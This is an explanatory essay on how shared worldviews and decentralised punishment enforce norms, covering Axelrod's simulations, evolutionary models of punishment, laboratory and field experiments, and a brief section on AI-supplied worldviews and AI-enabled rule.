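# Self-policing societies: how shared worldviews can replace central authority in enforcing norms

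## What a self-policing society is and how its parts fit together

In a self-policing society, members punish rule-breakers and restrain themselves from breaking rules without orders from a central authority. Small foraging bands come close to this, settling most matters by talk, mockery and criticism. Modern states rely on police and courts for some offences and on ordinary people's disapproval for a great many others.

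Lawyers, economists, sociologists and philosophers have all written about how societies police themselves, from different starting points. Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that people without a state would live in a war of every man against every man, and many analysts of law still treat the state as the main source of order. In *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, the legal scholar Ellickson calls this view "legal centralism", a term he borrows from the economist Oliver Williamson, and argues that it is deeply misleading. He gives the example of a professor who, on an ordinary day, is thinking about her duties to shop for the evening meal, attend a faculty meeting and read a colleague's draft as promised, none of which a court would enforce.

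### The basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to act, which others back with their reactions. People in a queue at a bus stop, for example, expect later arrivals to stand at the back, think they ought to, and object if someone pushes in. Social scientists have never settled on one definition, but *Norms*, an encyclopedia entry, identifies three elements that many definitions share: a rule for or against some behaviour, rewards or punishments that come from outside the person, and a group whose members recognise the rule and feel entitled to enforce it.

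A habit can be universal without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do regardless of what they expect of others. A norm can also be in force when hardly anyone is seen following it. The entry cites the anthropologist Turnbull, who reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik went out alone and avoided accepting gifts. They did this to stay out of situations in which others would expect them to share, which they would not have needed to do if the sharing norm had lapsed.

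A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes on a person for breaking a norm, from gossip to violence. In the bus stop example, it is a sharp remark. Mild sanctions can add up to heavy ones. Ellickson notes that gossip about plagiarism can devastate an academic's career even if no committee meets.

A central authority is a body, usually a state, with officials whose job is to detect and punish offences, such as ticket inspectors on buses. In decentralised enforcement, ordinary people each decide for themselves to sanction an offender, as when several strangers in a queue independently tell a man who pushed in to go to the back.

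When a man pushes into the middle of a queue of strangers, only the people behind him lose a place. If a woman at the front scolds him anyway, that is third-party punishment, meaning punishment by someone the offence did not harm. Her scolding is harder to explain than a complaint from the person directly behind him, who has a place to defend.

A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about how things are and what is right, which people use to judge new cases. (An ideology is a worldview with a political programme.) For example, someone who believes that everybody's time counts equally needs no special rule about paying a student to stand in line for concert tickets, because she can work out for herself that this is using money to jump the queue. Someone who believes that people should be free to buy and sell whatever they like will see nothing wrong with it. Both of them queue for the bus,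 so a list of the norms they already follow would not have predicted this disagreement.

The closest idea to this in classical sociology is Talcott Parsons's common value system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parsons held that children absorb their society's values until they want to conform, and that these shared values hold the society together. The entry also criticizes this account. Parsons did not explain where a value system comes from or how it changes. People's beliefs about what they ought to do do not consistently predict what they actually do. And new norms sometimes form quickly among strangers, which should not happen if norms depend on a long upbringing. So a shared worldview does not guarantee an orderly society, and how one leads to the other still needs to be explained.

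### Who might react to an offence

At the 2014 World Cup, the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an Italian defender, Giorgio Chiellini, on the shoulder. Ellickson uses the incident to distinguish five possible sources of control. In the table below, the first three columns follow his scheme, and the last applies it to the bite.

| Who controls | By what rules | With what sanction | After a bite |
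| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person acting | Internalised norms, personal ethics | Self-punishment | Guilt |
| The person acted upon | Norms, contracts | Personal retaliation | Rough play, or a bite in return |
| Other people, acting separately | Norms | Retaliation on the victim's behalf | Gossip, ostracism |
| Organisations | The organisation's rules | Penalties from the organisation | A ban and a fine |
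| Governments | Law | State enforcement | Prosecution, damages |

FIFA, the private association that runs the World Cup, barred Suárez for four months from the matches it supervises, barred him from Uruguay's next nine games, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. Brazilian prosecutors did nothing, Chiellini did not sue, and Ellickson found no sign over the next two years that opponents had taken revenge on the field.

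FIFA has a disciplinary committee and an appeal committee, which makes it a small central authority, so its punishment of the bite was not self-policing even though no state took part. Writers on private order do not always distinguish "without the state" from "without officials", and the second is what matters here. A self-policing society relies on people who restrain themselves and on bystanders who punish without holding any office (the first and third rows of the table).

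### The jobs that any enforcement system must do

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a review of research on legal order, Hadfield and Weingast argue that most explanations assume what they are meant to explain. Some start from a government that can already impose penalties, and others from people who already value fairness or obeying the law. Neither kind is much help to anyone trying to build order where there is none, because neither explains how to create a good government or respect for the law.

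"Share a worldview" has the same problem, because it doesn't explain how anyone would catch a thief. To make the idea testable, we have to break enforcement into separate jobs and ask who would do each one.

- Deciding what counts as an offence. In a state, legislatures write the rules and courts settle doubtful cases. People with a common worldview would reason from its principles to a verdict, each in their own head.
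- Noticing offences. A state employs police, inspectors and auditors to look. Believers would notice things in the course of their day, and the offender, if he is a believer too, always knows what he did.
- Finding someone willing to pay the cost of punishing. A state raises taxes and pays wages. Believers would have to punish at their own expense, because they feel it a duty or because they fear for their own standing if they look away.
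- Getting punishers to act on the same cases. A court judgment names the offender, and officials down the line carry it out. Believers have no such order to follow, so each would need to expect that the others also see the act as wrong.
- Passing the system on. A state keeps written laws and trains new recruits to replace the old. Believers would bring up children, and win over newcomers, to see things as they do.

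Some of these are harder for a worldview to do than others. The last looks the easiest, at least where the norms are simple. Kelly, Westra and Setman report in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* that humans tend from an early age to pick up the norms of the people around them and enforce them on others. Noticing offences is easy in some places and very hard in others. In a close-knit group, Ellickson points out, people have good information about how everyone has behaved and expect to go on dealing with one another. Strangers in a city have neither advantage, and an offence such as tax fraud leaves little for a neighbour to see.

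A more serious obstacle is that everyone gains when offenders are punished, but each person would rather somebody else took on the quarrel, the lost customer or the risk of a punch (the second-order free-rider problem). Punishers must also agree on whom to punish. A dishonest shopkeeper loses little when one customer stops buying from him, but a boycott by the whole town can close his shop. Conviction alone will not produce that boycott if half the town thinks he did nothing wrong. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, argue that a society can deter offences through purely decentralised punishment, without police, but only if an institution supplies a common way of classifying acts as wrongful or not.

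States have similar problems. Wages do not guarantee that a policeman will do his job, because an offender can offer him more to look the other way. Hadfield and Weingast cite work on this problem by the economists Becker and Stigler, and work by Basu in which the law mainly helps officials coordinate on what each of them will enforce. A statute has no practical effect if the police will not arrest and judges will not convict. A central authority therefore rests partly on a kind of self-policing among its own staff, so most real societies rely on belief to some degree and differ in how much they rely on officials.

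### Three claims about worldview and authority

The claim that shared belief keeps order can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Claims about how a shared worldview helps enforce norms vary in strength, as tram fares illustrate. The strongest claim is that a worldview replaces authority. The city employs no inspectors, and passengers pay because they think it right and glare at those who don't. A weaker claim is that a worldview reduces the need for authority. Most passengers would pay anyway, so the city needs inspectors on only one tram in fifty instead of one in five. The weakest claim is that a worldview only justifies what authority does. Posters praise civic duty, but inspectors ride every tram and people pay because of them.

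In principle, one could tell these claims apart by changing one thing at a time. One test would be to withdraw the inspectors for good. If passengers kept paying and kept glaring at fare-dodgers, belief had replaced authority. Another would be to keep the number of inspectors fixed while belief fades. If fare-dodging then rose, belief had been saving the city money, and if nothing changed, the posters had no effect. Such clean tests are rare in history. Habits can outlast the beliefs behind them for years, so a short test is biased towards the first claim. Private sanctions may also work only because a court stands behind them. If a trader settles with an angry customer, an observer can't tell whether he did it to protect his reputation or because he knew she could sue.

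The third claim also tends to turn into the second. Even if a justification has no effect on passengers, it may affect inspectors. If inspectors believe in the system, they will take fewer bribes and need less supervision, so belief still makes authority easier to maintain, but by changing how inspectors behave.

Some evidence bears on the middle claim. Hadfield and Weingast cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, which found that people are more likely to comply with legal rules when they believe the rules treat them fairly. This finding about compliance makes savings on enforcement plausible, but it does not show how many fewer police a government would need. Ellickson similarly argues that the legal system usually has less to do where a state lets associations reward and punish their members.

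Shared beliefs need not replace central authority across a whole society. Among the cattlemen of Shasta County in rural California, whom Ellickson studied for an earlier book, norms forbade taking a dispute over straying cattle to court but allowed a lawsuit when a vehicle hit an animal on a public highway. Neighbours handled one kind of dispute entirely themselves, although the courts remained open. It is therefore better to ask whether belief replaces authority in a particular case than whether it can do so in general, and the answer may differ from one kind of offence to another.

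### The question about AI

Priests, parties, schools and newspapers have all supplied worldviews. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language, might come to do so too, since people can ask them what happened, what it means and who was in the wrong. The question is whether people could come to enforce a worldview supplied by AI systems when no law, ruler or machine requires them to punish anyone. Large numbers of people would have to take up much the same view from these systems, then act on it against others even though doing so left them somewhat worse off. People who took up the view would not necessarily enforce it, since many people hold firm opinions about how their neighbours should live and never voice them.

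A more familiar worry is that a ruler could use AI to replace police and soldiers. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, as when soldiers decline to fire or clerks deliberately lose a file. A ruler whose machines do the watching and shooting no longer depends on them, so what the population thinks might stop mattering. Enforcement through an AI-supplied worldview still depends on what people think, because they do the enforcing. Both might lead to stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control that nobody can dislodge, but the defences against one would do little against the other.

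Rules about who may command armed drones or run a surveillance network are aimed at the ruler. They do not stop people from ending a friendship, withdrawing an invitation or giving a job to somebody else. Most of these acts are lawful, and many leave no record. Nobody has to intend the outcome either, since a firm with no political aim could build a popular product that changes what millions of people regard as an offence. A dissident in a self-policing society has to hide from her neighbours, whereas under a machine police force she can at least hope that they are privately on her side.

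The second danger is also harder to recognise, because self-policing is not bad in itself. It also keeps people from hurting one another and gets them to wait their turn for the bus. An outside observer who saw people punish offenders without being told to could not tell from that alone whether something had gone wrong. The observer would need to know what people were punishing, how they had come to think it an offence, and whether they could still change their minds.

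## Why anyone pays the cost of punishing: the models

The second-order free-rider problem is named after people who obey a norm but leave others to punish violators. If twenty households share a well, a household that draws more than its share is an ordinary free rider, and one that takes only its share but leaves its neighbours to confront the offender is a second-order free rider.

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) list three ways social scientists had dealt with the problem, and find all of them unsatisfactory. Some assume that a state does the punishing, which doesn't explain how people managed before states existed. Others assume that punishing is free, but even a tiny cost brings the problem back. A third group add people who punish the non-punishers, then people who punish those who fail to do that, and so on forever. Henrich and Boyd call this cogent, but doubt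 that anyone behaves that way.

In the evolutionary models in this section, strategies that score well become more common, either because people copy them or because the people who use them have more offspring. Punishers survive only if they score about as well as people who obey the norm but never punish.

### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published two computer simulations of norms that became the starting point for much of this work. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt both from his description. In the first, the norms game, each of 20 players has a level of boldness (willingness to break the norm) and a level of vengefulness (willingness to punish), both between 0 and 1.

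1. A player gets an opportunity to break the norm, and learns how likely each other player is to see it. The computer draws this chance at random every time.
2. If his boldness is higher than the chance, he breaks the norm. He gains 3 points and every other player loses 1.
3. Each player who sees the offence punishes it with a probability equal to her vengefulness. Punishing costs her 2 points and costs the offender 9.
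4. After everyone has had four opportunities, the computer creates a new generation. Players who scored well above the average (by at least one standard deviation) get two copies, those equally far below it get none, and the rest get one. Small random changes creep in during copying.

If each of the other 19 players has a 0.1 chance of seeing an offence, and a witness punishes with probability 0.2, the offender can expect 19 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38 punishments. At 9 points each, he loses an average of 3.42 points. He gains 3 points from the offence, so on average he ends up 0.42 points worse off than if he had obeyed. A player who cared only about his own score would therefore obey the norm.

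The other players do worse than he does, and the punishers among them do worst.

| Player | Expected change in score from the offence |
| --- | --- |
| Offender | 3 − 3.42 = −0.42 |
| Bystander who never punishes | −1 |
| Bystander who punishes one time in five | −1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 2) = −1.04 |
| Bystander who always punishes | −1 − (0.1 × 2) = −1.20 |

Every bystander suffers the same harm, and punishing doesn't undo it. If the punishment discourages later offences, that also helps all bystanders equally. So those who never punish always score higher than those who do. Even a small gap adds up. If the other 19 players all took all four of their opportunities at this level of risk, a player who always punished would expect to see 7.6 offences and lose 15.2 points by punishing them. A player who never punished would avoid that loss.

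Deterrence soon fails as punishers become rarer. If witnesses punish with probability 0.17 instead of 0.2, the expected penalty drops below the 3 points gained by breaking the norm, so an offender gains on average. Offending can spread even when it loses points, because, as Galan and Izquierdo point out, evolution depends on how players score relative to one another. The offender in the table has lost points, but fewer than anyone else, so his strategy spreads. With these numbers, witnesses would have to punish with a probability of about 0.24 before offenders scored lower than the people they hurt.

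Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. According to Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, two runs ended with bold players and almost no punishment, two with little boldness and little vengefulness, and one with a norm partly in place. Low boldness may not last when vengefulness is also low. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the game, bold players died out early, while vengefulness was still around a half, and then vengefulness fell too. In one run, a random change produced a single bold player around the 60th generation. Hardly anyone was left to punish him, and his copies took over.

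Axelrod concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this by running the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations; the norm almost always collapsed. They also showed mathematically that the only state that can resist a single player's change of strategy is one where everybody is fully bold and nobody punishes.

### Punishing those who do not punish

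Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about how to react to offences. In his second game, a player who sees an offence and doesn't punish it also commits an offence. Each of the remaining 18 players is as likely to notice this as to notice the original offence. Those who notice it are as likely to punish it as they would be to punish the original offence, and they lose the same amount by doing so.

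In the example above, a witness who doesn't punish saves 2 points but can now expect to lose 18 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 9 = 3.24 points for it, so she does better by punishing. Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations, and the norm took hold in all of them.

Someone must also take on the burden of punishing witnesses who stay silent. Axelrod avoided a third layer of sanctions by giving each player a single level of vengefulness, so that anyone who punishes offenders also punishes those who let them off. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm could hardly last without this link, because players who obeyed and left enforcement to others would do better. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, broadly replicated Axelrod's results but did not find the link necessary. They also found that metanorms fail between groups of unequal power unless a more elaborate system of sanctions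 backs them up.

The more serious problem appeared when Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game for longer. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but after a million it had collapsed in nearly 70% of the 1,000 runs, according to Mahmoud and colleagues.

The norm's success starts its collapse. Once boldness is very low, players commit only offences that hardly anyone is likely to see, and a witness who ignores such an offence is just as unlikely to be caught. If the chance of being seen in the worked example falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected penalty for staying silent falls to 1.62 points, less than the 2 points a player loses by punishing. Forgiving players then do better, vengefulness declines, and silence becomes even safer, until being bold raises a player's score again.

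When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from breaking the norm from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, a result they call strange. The stronger temptation keeps visible offences coming, so players who fail to punish them keep getting caught.

Other changes had the opposite effect. Axelrod's payoffs are extreme: in a single round, a player can gain at most 3 points by offending but could in principle lose 171 for the offence and 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo divided the stakes of the second-level punishment by ten, which they thought more realistic, citing Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at those who fail to complain about him. With the smaller stakes, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. It also collapsed quickly when the program selected which players to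 copy by comparing random pairs.

However, the replication's results too depended on a detail, how the program copied players when nobody offended. In that case every player scores zero, so the average and the standard deviation are both zero. Technically, every player is then one standard deviation above the average and gets two copies. This produces 40 players, of which the program discards 20 at random, and that can lower vengefulness by chance. In one example from Mahmoud and colleagues, average vengefulness drops from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation. When they allowed only one copy each in this case, 128 of 1,000 long runs (13%) ended in collapse.

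The rate of random change also matters, but its effect is not simple. Mahmoud and colleagues saw collapse in about 80% of runs at a rate of 0.005 and in none at 0.0001, and they could not fully explain the pattern.

A rule for handling ties can move the failure rate from 70% to 13%, so neither figure is much of a guide to how long a real norm will last. It is also unclear how much real time a generation represents. The more useful finding is that metanorms work only if others notice when a witness stays silent and make silence worse for her than speaking up. A small office might meet that condition for open rudeness, but probably not for padded expense claims.

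### Why punishment can hold up any norm

So far the norm has been useful, since every offence hurts the other players, but punishment can also enforce norms that are not useful. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that if people punish both offenders and those who fail to punish, they can keep almost any behaviour in place, including behaviour that harms everyone.

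Imagine a village where each household must burn a tenth of its grain after the harvest, a custom that helps nobody. The villagers refuse to trade with any household that keeps all its grain, or with anyone who breaks this boycott. A household that stops burning saves some grain but loses its trading partners, which is worse. A neighbour who trades with it out of pity loses her partners too. No household can gain by stopping alone, even though they would all be better off if they stopped together.

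The algebra in Henrich and Boyd's later model shows the same thing. C is the cost of obeying, B is the benefit obeying brings to the group, N is the size of the group, *p* is the share of members who punish, and ρ is what each punisher takes from an offender. Leaving aside occasional mistakes, members do better by obeying when N*p*ρ is greater than C. B does not appear in this condition because offenders and obedient members share the benefit equally, so the condition would be the same even if B were zero or negative.

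This matters for ideologies because many of them include a metanorm. If followers believe that anyone who shields a heretic or a class enemy shares their guilt, they have a reason to punish those who are lenient as well as the offenders. Such an ideology can last no matter how badly it serves the people who live under it, so its survival is not evidence that it is true or useful, or even that most people privately accept it. A harmful custom that historians try to explain by some hidden benefit may have none.

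The result applies only to norms that nearly everyone already enforces, and it doesn't explain how a harmful norm becomes so widely enforced. The penalty also has to be worse than obeying, so a norm that demands great sacrifices needs many punishers or harsh ones. The result shares the weakness of the metanorms game, because people have to notice leniency to punish it.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd's own solution stops the regress of punishers after a limited number of steps. In their model, people learn how to behave by copying whoever is doing best and, to a lesser degree, whatever most people do. Copying the successful discourages punishing, since non-punishers do slightly better, but copying the majority helps sustain it as long as most people already punish.

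Without punishment, people would keep cooperating only if their tendency to copy the majority were stronger than their tendency to copy the successful, with a weight above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Henrich and Boyd consider this extremely unlikely, because no new practice could spread in such a society.

Punishing needs much less support from majority-copying. When almost everyone obeys, only occasional mistakes call for punishment, so people who shirk it save very little. The weight that majority-copying needs is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the cost of punishing and divided by the cost of being punished. If people make mistakes 1% of the time and punishing costs half as much as being punished, the required weight is about 0.005.

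Punishing non-punishers is rarer still, since one person must break the norm by mistake and another must fail to punish them by mistake. In a group of 20, the weight people must give to following the majority falls to about 0.001, and it keeps falling by the same factor at each further stage. However weak the tendency to follow the majority, at some stage it outweighs the small benefit of shirking. Punishment at that stage then makes shirking at the stage below worse than punishing, and so on down to the original norm.

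Henrich and Boyd's model, unlike Axelrod's, doesn't require a single trait to govern every kind of punishment. A person can punish offenders and ignore non-punishers, or the reverse. Henrich and Boyd also show that conformity and punishment can together get people to obey even when the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of obeying. They suggest this may be why Americans pay more tax than fear of punishment would justify, and why they wait in line.

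The extra stages help only if the error rate is lower than one divided by the group size. That is 5% for a group of 20, which seems achievable, but 0.01% for a town of 10,000 in which everybody might punish everybody else. The model also starts with punishers in the majority. If most people don't punish, the same tendency to copy the majority keeps punishers in the minority, and Henrich and Boyd say that this part of their model gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

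### Competition between groups

One way to choose between the two outcomes is to let groups compete. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) sets out to explain why people punish even in one-off encounters, where they can expect nothing in return. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis) similarly explores the idea that many people are disposed to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when punishing leaves the punishers worse off than other members.

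Such a disposition could survive if groups with many punishers did better than groups with few. The usual objection is that people who make sacrifices for their group lose out to its selfish members faster than the group can gain on its rivals. This is less of a problem for punishers than for people who are simply generous. A generous person makes sacrifices all the time, but a punisher makes them only when somebody offends, which is rare in a group full of punishers. A punisher's disadvantage therefore shrinks as punishers become common. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that a modest advantage for the whole group can then outweigh this disadvantage.

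For this to work, groups have to stay different from one another even though people move between them. Henrich and Boyd think that genes mix too quickly among human groups for the groups to stay genetically different, but that customs can stay distinct. A group with a useful custom might grow faster or win wars, or its neighbours might imitate it because it looks prosperous.

Competition between groups is also the only force in these models that favours useful norms over harmful ones. A village that burns its grain should in time lose people, land or imitators to one that doesn't. But this requires a rival village near enough for people to compare the two. If every village in the region burns its grain, or if nobody is allowed to hear how others live, the custom can go on indefinitely.

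Boyd, Gintis and Bowles see two problems with the group explanation. Punishing may harm a group more than the extra cooperation helps it, in which case groups with punishers would lose to groups without them. The explanation also works best when punishers are already common. The first few punishers in a population would face many offenders and bear the burden alone.

### Punishing only when enough others will join

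*A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew 2007) discusses one proposal, by Hauert and colleagues, for how punishment could get started. Their model includes people who stay out of the common project and support themselves alone. This allows punishers to spread even when they are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles accept that the model may describe some forms of cooperation. It seems less useful for explaining a society's general norms, since a villager can refuse to join a fishing party but can't easily opt out of the rules about theft or marriage.

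The other proposal is Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's own. They argue that earlier models of punishment were unrealistic because each punisher attacks every offender alone, regardless of the odds. Anthropologists report that people gossip first, find out who agrees with them, and act only if they expect to succeed.

In the model, groups of 18 people interact for 25 periods on average. Punishers begin by signalling that they are willing to punish, which requires some sacrifice. If enough others signal too, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do nothing, and lose only what they sacrificed to signal. The sacrifice has to be large enough that faking the signal isn't worthwhile.

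Punishers also lose less when more of them take part. In the main version of the model, each punisher's loss falls with the square of the number taking part. If four people punish together, each loses a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, and their combined loss is a quarter of that amount.

This changes the second-order free-rider problem. If a group has exactly as many punishers as it needs and one drops out, punishment stops, and so does the cooperation she benefits from. If the group has more than enough, she would do better to leave the punishing to others. The two effects balance when the population is a mixture of punishers and people who cooperate but never punish, so these free riders persist without driving out the punishers.

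When only four of the 18 members punish, the group still gets about two thirds of the gains it could reach with higher thresholds.

When groups form at random, selection favours punishers only once they reach a certain share of the population, because rare punishers spend effort on signals that nobody answers. Punishers can spread from very small numbers if group members are slightly related (0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging bands), if cooperation brings the group four times what members put in, and if each punisher needs no more than three others to join. They can't if cooperation brings only twice what members put in. Strangers in a modern city are less related than members of a foraging band, so on this model they would need some event that brought many willing punishers together at once.

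Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also assume that offenders never retaliate against the people who cooperate. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), a modelling study whose title states its result, drops that assumption. This is a serious objection because real offenders often have friends. A gang can gossip, count its supporters and wait until it outnumbers its target, just as its victims can, and acting together makes punishing easier for each member of either group. Strength in numbers helps whichever side more bystanders are prepared to join, so the model's optimistic result depends on most bystanders agreeing on who the offender is.

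## How often people punish rule-breakers: experiments and field studies

Modellers assume that some players will punish rule-breakers. To find out whether real people will pay to punish, economists give them money and let them spend it on fining one another.

### Fines in the laboratory

In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each of four players 20 units of money. Players could put any number into a common pool, which the experimenters enlarged and divided equally, so someone who put in nothing still got a quarter of it. In one condition, players could then give up one unit of their own to take three from another player. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary, contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they couldn't.

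*Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports that 84.3% of players paid to punish at least once in a game of several rounds. This doesn't mean that a free rider had an 84% chance of being fined each time. The players knew they would never meet the same people again, so they could not profit from a free rider's better behaviour later. Showing off doesn't seem to be the main motive either. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* notes that across several such experiments, people often punished even when others could not see it straight away.

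Free riders in a public goods game take money from the whole group, so everyone who punishes them is also a victim. To test whether outsiders punish too, researchers in Zurich ran a three-player game with 66 students. Player A had 100 points and could give up to half of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points, which A's choice could not affect, and could spend them to fine A. Each point C spent took three points from A. Whenever A gave less than half, about 60% of the C players were willing to fine him.

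The outsiders' fines were not quite large enough to deter a selfish player. A player who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and kept 58, compared with 50 if he had shared equally. A follow-up with 92 students compared outsiders with victims. For every 10 points by which a player fell short of an equal split, victims took about 14 points from him and outsiders about 6. Giving less than half never left a player better off when the victim could punish, but it did when only an outsider could. In real life, several outsiders might punish the same offender, unless the second-order free-rider problem stops them.

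### The same games in fifteen populations

Swiss university students may not be typical of people in general. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, by Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, describes similar games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and city workers. Players divided a day's local wage. An outsider received half a day's wage and could pay a fifth of it to fine someone who shared unfairly.

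Two-thirds of the outsiders were willing to punish a player who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28% among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, people punished more often as the split became less equal.

Differences between populations accounted for 38% of the variation in how readily outsiders punished, while age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth on their own explained only 11%. Populations that punished more also gave more in a separate game where nobody could punish. One would expect this if punishment and generosity spread together as customs, but a correlation across 14 populations (the researchers left the students out) can't show which came first.

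Some people also punished generosity. Henrich and colleagues used a game in which one player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. In six populations, receivers became more likely to reject offers as the offers rose above half the sum. In two of these populations, at least half the receivers rejected an offer of the entire sum.

Antisocial punishment means penalizing people who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied it in 2008 with the public goods game, and Balafoutas and Nikiforakis used their data to work out who got punished in three cities. People who had contributed less than their peers on average received 62.8% of punishments in Athens, 61.7% in Nottingham and 69.9% in Zurich. The rest, at least three in ten in each city, went to people who had contributed as much or more. Some of these may have been revenge for earlier fines.

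Models in which only cooperators punish therefore leave out punishment by non-cooperators, which is common. Outsiders seem to be better at targeting rule-breakers than players with a stake in the game. When the Zurich researchers had outsiders watch two players who could cooperate with or exploit each other, 46% of the outsiders fined a player who exploited a cooperative partner, and 4% to 8% fined a player who cooperated. However, this result comes from only 24 outsiders in one city.

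### Guala's objection

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued that we can learn little from experiments like these about how people enforce norms outside the laboratory. He reviewed the anthropological literature and found no evidence that people in small societies without leaders use costly material punishment, except in conflicts over sex. He suggested that people punish so much in the laboratory because the restraints of ordinary life are missing. For example, most experiments don't let punished players retaliate, or let players talk to an offender before fining them.

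Some experiments let punished players retaliate. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis cite one in which 89.6% of players punished when nobody could retaliate and 68.8% did when the target could. In another, where a punishment could set off a long feud, the share fell from 81.3% to 63.5%. The threat of retaliation discouraged people, but most still punished. However, they risked only their earnings from the experiment, and retaliation outside the lab can be violent. A pensioner in Munich was severely beaten after he asked two teenagers to stop smoking in a subway station.

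The economist Marco Casari replied differently, pointing out that people outside the laboratory can punish in several ways, such as by withholding rewards. If some of these ways require less sacrifice, it isn't surprising that people rarely choose one that requires more. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis add that people in small societies meet repeatedly, so the anthropological record can't show what they would do to a stranger.

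In reply, Casari accepts that costly punishment is rare and disputes only what this means. Guala's criticism therefore still applies to anyone who uses laboratory rates to predict how often people punish in everyday life. It is less of a problem for the idea of a self-policing society, because a snub can hurt an offender even when the punisher gives up almost nothing. The Hadza results fit Guala's account fairly well, since these nomadic foragers were among the least willing to pay to have someone fined.

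### Breaking rules in front of strangers

To test what people do when they don't know they are in an experiment, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis ran one in Syntagma, the main subway station in Athens. Over four working days in 2011, their team broke norms 300 times in front of passengers. Sometimes an experimenter dropped a bottle or a piece of paper on the floor. Other times, an experimenter blocked the left side of an escalator, which Athenians leave free for people who want to walk, and ignored the first request to move, counting passengers as punishers only if they insisted.

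Other teams later staged littering in Germany, Switzerland and New York. The table gives the share of offences in which somebody confronted the offender.

| Place | Offence | Confronted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athens | Blocking an escalator | 19.3% |
| Athens | Littering | 4% |
| Cologne | Littering with a coffee cup | 14.9% |
| Cologne | Littering with a large bag of rubbish | 14.4% |
| Swiss cities | Littering with a bottle | 10% |
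| New York | Littering with a bottle | 4% |

In Athens, passengers punished 35 of the 300 offences, or 11.7%. In the public goods game there, 88.6% of players paid to punish, about the same as in Nottingham, so Athenians aren't unusually timid. The first figure is a share of offences and the second is a share of players, but that difference alone can't explain such a wide gap.

More people said they would be bothered by littering than by a blocked escalator, yet passengers confronted litterers much less often. In surveys, people said they kept quiet mainly because they feared the offender's reaction, and they thought litterers were more likely to retaliate. A passenger stuck behind someone on an escalator is also closer to being a victim, although the delay was only about eight seconds.

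Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, repeated the littering test in Bern, Zurich and New York, and found that people preferred subtler reactions. Fradera (2016), in *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, reports that in their study, Swiss bystanders shook their heads or muttered to friends in a quarter of cases and picked up the bottle themselves in 13%. Nearly half of the Swiss cases and a third of those in New York drew a reaction of some kind.

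Bystanders were also more likely to challenge the litterer when the surroundings were clean. They did so in nearly 8% of cases when the researchers had tidied the area around the bin, but in less than 3% when the researchers had surrounded the bin with rubbish bags. Enforcement may therefore weaken where people break a norm most often, which would make a decline in compliance hard to reverse.

*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) tested Casari's point directly in Cologne. In each of 404 cases, a woman dropped litter near a passenger standing alone on a station platform. In half of them, she then dropped a pack of books, apparently by accident. About 12% of passengers helped her, compared with 42.9% when there was no littering in an earlier experiment at the same location.

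About three passengers in ten withheld help from the woman because she had littered, twice the share who confronted litterers in Cologne. Passengers also confronted her less often when they could withhold help instead (9.4% compared with 19.8%). This supports Casari's view that people will replace a sanction that is burdensome to impose with one that is easier. A study that counts only confrontations will therefore miss much of the punishment.

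### Two weeks of ordinary life

Most offences that people care about involve somebody they know. For *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (2020), Molho, Tybur and colleagues sent 257 Dutch adults a short survey every evening for two weeks, asking whether they had experienced or heard about behaviour they thought wrong and what they had done about it. Participants reported at least one case in 43% of completed surveys.

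They had told someone else about the behaviour in 44.1% of these cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. When they had been present, they confronted the offender about as often as they gossiped.

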